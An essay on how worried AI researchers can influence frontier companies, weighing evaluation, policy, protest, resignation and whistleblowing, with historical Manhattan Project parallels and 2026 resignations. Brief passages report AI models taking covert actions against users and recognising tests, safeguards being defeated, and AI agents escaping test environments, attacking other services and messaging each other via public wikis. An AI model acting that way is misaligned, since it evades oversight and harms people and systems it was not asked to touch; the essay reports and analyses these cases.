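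Government institutes can see more than most outsiders. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported progress. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it has relied on voluntary agreements for early access to their models. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, well below what a frontier company pays.

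Independent evaluators depend on the companies even more. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training models not to act covertly against their users' wishes. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models also became better at recognising tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Apollo couldn't have run this experiment alone, because it needed OpenAI to retrain the models. METR takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, but it has also needed them to provide access. Insiders could help, and Alexander suggests that organised staff should demand a deadline for giving evaluators the same access as employees.

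People who work on policy don't need access to unreleased models. Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Such groups don't need the companies' permission to work, but they live mostly on donations, which can come from wealth the companies created. Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity, and some of the proceeds may well go to safety organisations. Opposing a rich company can also be unpleasant. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode and its lawyer Nathan Calvin, who called it intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics.

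Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents it would never show an evaluator. They can also be expensive. In September 2025 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But courts mostly deal with harm that somebody has already suffered, so litigation is better suited to copyright or injuries from chatbots than to a catastrophe that may be years away. A machine-learning researcher could contribute as an expert witness, though probably not full-time.

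Protest needs the least from the companies and pays the least. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence attract few people when their demands are hedged, such as asking each chief executive to pause if all the others do. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* more bluntly called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026 and demand a freeze. Its partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, whose members have many reasons to dislike AI besides the fear of extinction. A researcher would add little by joining the crowd. She could do more by explaining the danger to these groups and telling them that she had turned down a job at an AI company because of it, although someone who had worked there could tell them more.

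## Leaving, and what it achieves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, began research on an atomic bomb in 1939 because he feared Hitler's scientists would build one. He thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Allies were designing their bomb. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him the Germans had given up their bomb programme. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve.

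Historians usually call Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that most of it was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, so his departure couldn't persuade anyone to follow him. The project went on without him, and he learned about the bombing of Hiroshima from the BBC.

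### The physicists who stayed

In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and put off thinking about its use until after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have ended when the German threat did, but feared for their careers.

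A few of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on condition that he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he and six colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Franck took their report to Washington but couldn't see the Secretary of War, so he left it with an aide. Days later four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

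Leo Szilárd, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons in 1939, wrote a petition to President Truman dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test. He and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender. Szilárd had asked Edward Teller to circulate an earlier version at Los Alamos, but Teller consulted Oppenheimer and declined. Groves held on to the petition until 1 August. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the first bomb fell on 6 August.

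So neither leaving nor petitioning changed what happened in 1945. The petitioners at least knew that a decision was coming and could argue about it, while Rotblat did not. But they had kept building the weapon, so by Kutz's standard they shared in the bombing more fully than Rotblat, who had contributed to the project but no longer meant it to succeed.

Both courses achieved more after the war. The Chicago scientists started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and helped win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946. Rotblat turned to medical physics and in 1957 helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. Leaving Los Alamos gave him moral standing, but he used it over five decades, and a researcher who expects a catastrophe soon doesn't think she has that long.

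Rotblat's decision was also simpler than hers in one respect, because a single piece of news removed his reason for being there. For someone who joined an AI company because of the race argument, the equivalent news would be that its less careful rivals had given up, and they haven't. She is more likely to leave because she has stopped believing the argument, as Shaya Zarkesh did at Anthropic.

### Earlier departures from AI companies

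Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. His refusal helped Vox expose the practice, and OpenAI then dropped it and let him keep the shares. Outsiders could check this result, unlike the results of most resignations. But the change concerned OpenAI's treatment of people who leave and didn't directly affect how it builds AI.

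Jan Leike resigned the next month, saying that safety had lost out to products. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, so he probably lost little by leaving. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post received 6.1 million views. Eleven days after the post, OpenAI announced a new safety committee with Sam Altman as a member, though it had just dissolved Leike's team.

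Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left on 9 February 2026 after about two years. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praises his colleagues and says he achieved what he wanted there, including developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that were deployed. He also says that "the world is in peril" from AI and a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for the organisation to live by its values. He had written about these pressures in internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He then chose a period of silence and hoped to study poetry. His letter reached about a million people in two days, but readers couldn't tell which decisions had troubled him.

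Zoë Hitzig gave a much more specific reason for leaving OpenAI the same week. In a *New York Times* essay that Scripps News summarises, she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she thought advertising based on these confidences would tempt OpenAI to influence its users and make them more dependent. OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its plans because of her. But her readers could watch for what she feared, and they could understand her objection without believing a catastrophe was coming.

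### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and less senior than Leike or Sharma, yet his resignation from Anthropic reached far more people. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked on pretraining at OpenAI since 2023. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon*, he moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it more open about safety. (International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) has him at OpenAI until July, which doesn't fit the four months he says he spent at Anthropic.)

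Reports also differ on the day he announced his resignation. Nolan says Monday, but most others, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), say late Tuesday. The blogger amuse, in *Follow the Power*, gives the time as 8:04 p.m. Eastern on Tuesday 8 September. The copy of the resignation post in Harici (2026) is dated 9 September, probably because it was already 12:04 a.m. on the 9th by Greenwich time.

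Coxon had taken his worries to his managers and thought about moving to a safety role. He decided against the move because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he talked to Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to go.

His thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints at length in Turkish, tried to explain why people build something they think might kill everyone. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they had to build it first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. He thought anyone who accepts the race and tries to speed up alignment should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He was hopeful about one option, an agreement between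 American companies to slow down, because the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier to imagine.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon also told WIRED that Anthropic was far more responsible than OpenAI and wasn't currently cutting corners. This seems to conflict with his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly, but the claims are compatible if racing is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. That seems to be what he meant, since he predicted that competition would eventually force Anthropic to skip steps. A colleague who trusted Anthropic to resist that pressure could accept everything he had observed there and still stay.

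He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up all of them. This made it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising for the power of the company's product. He kept shares in OpenAI, but in his thread he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

### What followed

Coxon's post had over 115 million views when he spoke to Axios the next day. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress were calling for action within days. They proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a select committee, and a ban on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes a bill from senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block the release of models that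 pose a catastrophic risk. Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, along with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had by then left Google DeepMind. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council warned that it could subpoena them. The speaker of the council asked the representatives to put a figure on the worst risk. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer didn't know, but said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

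Coxon's resignation achieved more than any earlier one, but less than it seemed to in the first week. Solender found little urgency among the Republicans who led Congress, and the House had only a few days left in session before the November elections. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his plan to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, as amuse points out, so the post helped a proposal that already existed. At the end of November, Dario Amodei was still arguing about what a federal law should contain.

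Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, since AI agents had recently been escaping from test environments. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres since February. In one survey, 64% of respondents thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. He suggests that the post set off an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. It also helped that Coxon had given the story to the *Wall Street Journal* beforehand, and that several professional advocates shared his thread within half an hour.

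The posts by Leike, Sharma and Coxon averaged about 41 million views, but most of those views went to Coxon's. Leike's and Sharma's each got less than a sixth of the average, so someone planning to resign should not count on reaching that many people.

### The charge of spreading fear

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thought Coxon had frightened people without good reason. As Willison recounts, Cantrill had once caused needless panic among less technical people himself, and learned that experts must not abuse the public's trust. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons that could cause extinction, but he is not an expert on either and didn't explain how a disaster would happen. Cantrill wanted to hear from a biologist.

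David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, complained that Coxon had disclosed nothing. Coxon had offered a forecast of what competition might do to a company, but had not revealed any hidden memo or incident.

Coxon had made two claims, that the people building AI think it could kill everyone and that they are right to worry. He was a good witness for the first. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed it while still working at Anthropic, and Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Cantrill has a point about the second claim, because people learn little about how to cause an epidemic from training models. But that experience does help them judge whether developers understand and control what they train, and a biologist would need developers' help to judge what future models could do.

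Sacks's complaint is accurate, but it matters less than he suggests. Voters may reasonably want to know what a company's staff believe about its product, even if the company has hidden nothing.

Coxon also told CNN that current AI does not threaten civilisation, but far fewer people will have heard that than the line about the end of the decade. A researcher who resigns can reduce the risk of misleading people by using her announcement to separate what she has seen from what she predicts. This may also help her cause. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

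### Joe Benton and David Robinson

Joe Benton had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When Coxon's thread appeared, Benton called it "broadly accurate". The following week he announced that he had left Anthropic two weeks earlier, so he had probably already left, or was about to, when he endorsed the thread. Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* gives his reasons, though one paragraph mistakenly attributes Coxon's career and words to him.

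Benton feared that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to disclose accidents, near misses and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and someone independent to check that they met minimum safety standards. These demands are easier to act on than a general warning, because a legislator could put most of them into a bill and a company could start on some at once.

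David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he admitted that resigning from OpenAI had become something of a cliché. He objected to the company's habit of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then fixing it. He thought the failures would grow more serious as the systems became more capable. Business Today reports that he wanted safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation.

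Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes two changes he called for. AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and nobody should build significantly more capable systems until a new science can show that they will behave safely when people aren't watching. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

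| Who left | Main reason given | Known cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence in the company's future conduct | Put about $1.7 million in shares at risk, later kept them | OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism |
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety came second to products | Probably small, as he soon joined Anthropic | Wide attention, a new safety committee |
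| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Difficulty of living by one's values | Not public | About a million views, no known change |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Not public | Press coverage, no known change |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to superintelligence | All his Anthropic shares | Over 115 million views, bills and hearings |
| Benton, Anthropic, September 2026 | To inform the public from outside | Not public | More pressure for transparency |
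| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | A culture of trial and error | Not public | OpenAI defended its approach |

Kokotajlo and Coxon made the best-known sacrifices and had the clearest effects. Two cases prove little, but giving up money shows that a person is sincere, and it makes a better news story. None of the seven is known to have changed how a company develops its models.

### When to go

A researcher who leaves early knows little about the company, but if she waits to learn more, her knowledge may no longer matter by the time she leaves. The Manhattan Project physicists faced the same problem. Rotblat left seven months before the first test and knew nothing about the plans for using the bomb. The petitioners knew a good deal more but signed only 20 days before Hiroshima.

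A simple model shows how the best time depends on the forecast. Suppose that what she can tell the world grows in proportion to t, the number of months she has worked at the company. Suppose too that the use anyone can make of her warning falls steadily, and reaches zero at month T, when events have passed the point of no return. The value of leaving is then proportional to

t × (T − t)

and this is highest when t is half of T. If T is 18, she should leave after nine months, which scores 81. Leaving after four months, as Coxon did, scores 56, and leaving after 16 scores only 32. If she thinks that T is as likely to be 12 as 18, the best time is after seven and a half months. If she has ten years, it is after five.

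The model is too simple in several ways. Researchers don't learn at a steady rate, and Coxon had learned about the industry for nearly three years before he joined Anthropic. The model also includes only the value of the warning. A researcher whose safety work is valuable gives up that work when she leaves, so she has a reason to stay longer. But she should be suspicious of this reason, because it will apply just as well next year.

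Someone who leaves early may have no misconduct to report yet. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he could only say that it wasn't doing so yet. If he had waited until it did, he could have reported it, and Sacks would have had less to complain about. But Coxon thought that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and if he was right, waiting might have left too little time for anyone to act on his report.

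### Planning to blow the whistle

Some researchers stay so that they can warn the world if something goes badly wrong. The critic who advises engineers never to join a frontier company has some sympathy with this plan but doubts that it will work. Companies fear leaks, so they will probably keep their most important secrets among senior staff, especially as the stakes rise, and a newcomer may never see the information she hoped to expose.

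He also thinks she will get only one chance to give a warning. The law may protect her job, but the company can still move her away from sensitive research. She will therefore be tempted to save her warning for something worse, and may wait too long. He also doubts she will know when to give it. Specialists already see plenty of evidence that the companies are taking excessive risks, but it is hard to predict what a politician would accept as proof.

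The events of 2026 support his doubt about access. Most of what the public learned about out-of-control AI agents came from investigators, not whistleblowers. The evaluator METR revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Willison describes how other outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service. Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own while collecting records to share with METR. A researcher who wants the truth to come out might do more by helping such investigations than by waiting to learn a secret.

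Talking to outside safety organisations can be risky too. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He says that talking to METR was his job. His colleague Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking OpenAI's intellectual property.

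OpenAI says that all three, including Jasmine Wang, broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. But until it explains what the three did, their former colleagues can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, so Wang's fear that they will keep quiet is reasonable whichever account is true.

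The firings support the critic's view that a person loses her access once the company stops trusting her. But people still listen to those who have left, even as their first-hand knowledge goes out of date. Coxon was still giving evidence a month after he resigned, and Kokotajlo was doing so more than two years after he left.

The record is mixed on whether whistleblowers need clear evidence. An AI system's attack on another company is about as clear a warning as anyone could expect, yet Congress reacted more strongly seven weeks later to a post that contained no new evidence. A whistleblower may not need to reveal a dramatic secret, but without one, her opponents can call her warning an opinion.

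The New York City Council is considering a measure to give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays for a violation they reported. This would make speaking up easier, but it would not help someone like Coxon, who had no violation to report.

### Leaving quietly, dissenting or doing less

A researcher who leaves quietly keeps her friendships and her chances of other work, and she avoids alarming people if she turns out to be mistaken. She also stops contributing to a project she thinks is wrong. But the company loses only her labour, and it can explain her departure however it likes, as Los Alamos could pass off Rotblat's as a family matter. Benton's example suggests a compromise in which she leaves first and speaks once she has worked out what to ask for. She should not agree to anything when she leaves that would prevent her from speaking later.

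If she stays and dissents openly, she keeps her access and her income, and people may take her more seriously. The News International argues that Coxon's warning moved Congress, where earlier ones had not, because Hubinger confirmed it within hours while still running a team at Anthropic. Each made the other more convincing, because Coxon had shown his sincerity by giving up his shares and Hubinger could know what senior people there believed. Albert Hirschman, who had first written about exit mainly as something that weakens voice, found a similar effect in East Germany in 1989, when the flight of so many citizens encouraged those who remained to protest.

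Some people have suggested staying and deliberately working badly. After OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in 2026, an engineer argued online that employees who objected didn't have to quit. They could just stop doing good work, such as by approving AI-written code without careful review or putting their energy into office politics.

An engineer may slow a company more by staying and doing half her work than by quitting. Suppose she normally adds 5 units to the speed of the AI race. If she quits and there is an 80% chance that someone equally good replaces her, the company can still expect 4 units on average. If she stays and does half her work, it gets 2.5.

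The main objection to the proposal is that it is dishonest. One critic said that every contract includes an unwritten understanding that neither side is trying to harm the other, and that an employee renews it each day by letting her colleagues believe she is on their side. Someone who no longer believes in the company can resign, so she can't claim that deceit was her only option. Another reader answered that employees sell their work and don't promise to share the company's aims. The engineer replied that OpenAI had broken trust first by abandoning its original charitable purpose. The critic accepted the engineer's point as legitimate, but said that anyone recommending underhand methods has to set out such reasons in full.

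Some people in the discussion distinguished between doing only what a contract requires and sabotage, such as hiding a fault in the code. An employee can do the first without lying to anyone. Pretending to review code is dishonest, and it is an odd thing for someone who fears a catastrophe to recommend, because a missed fault might help an AI system escape. Deliberately doing poor alignment work would be even worse. If managers came to suspect that worried employees were secretly holding back, they would have good reason to distrust all of them, including those who report bad test results.

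She could instead tell her manager which tasks she will no longer do. The company might keep her on for her other work, and she would then have slowed it down a little without deceiving anyone. If it dismisses her, it will at least know that her colleagues can find out why.
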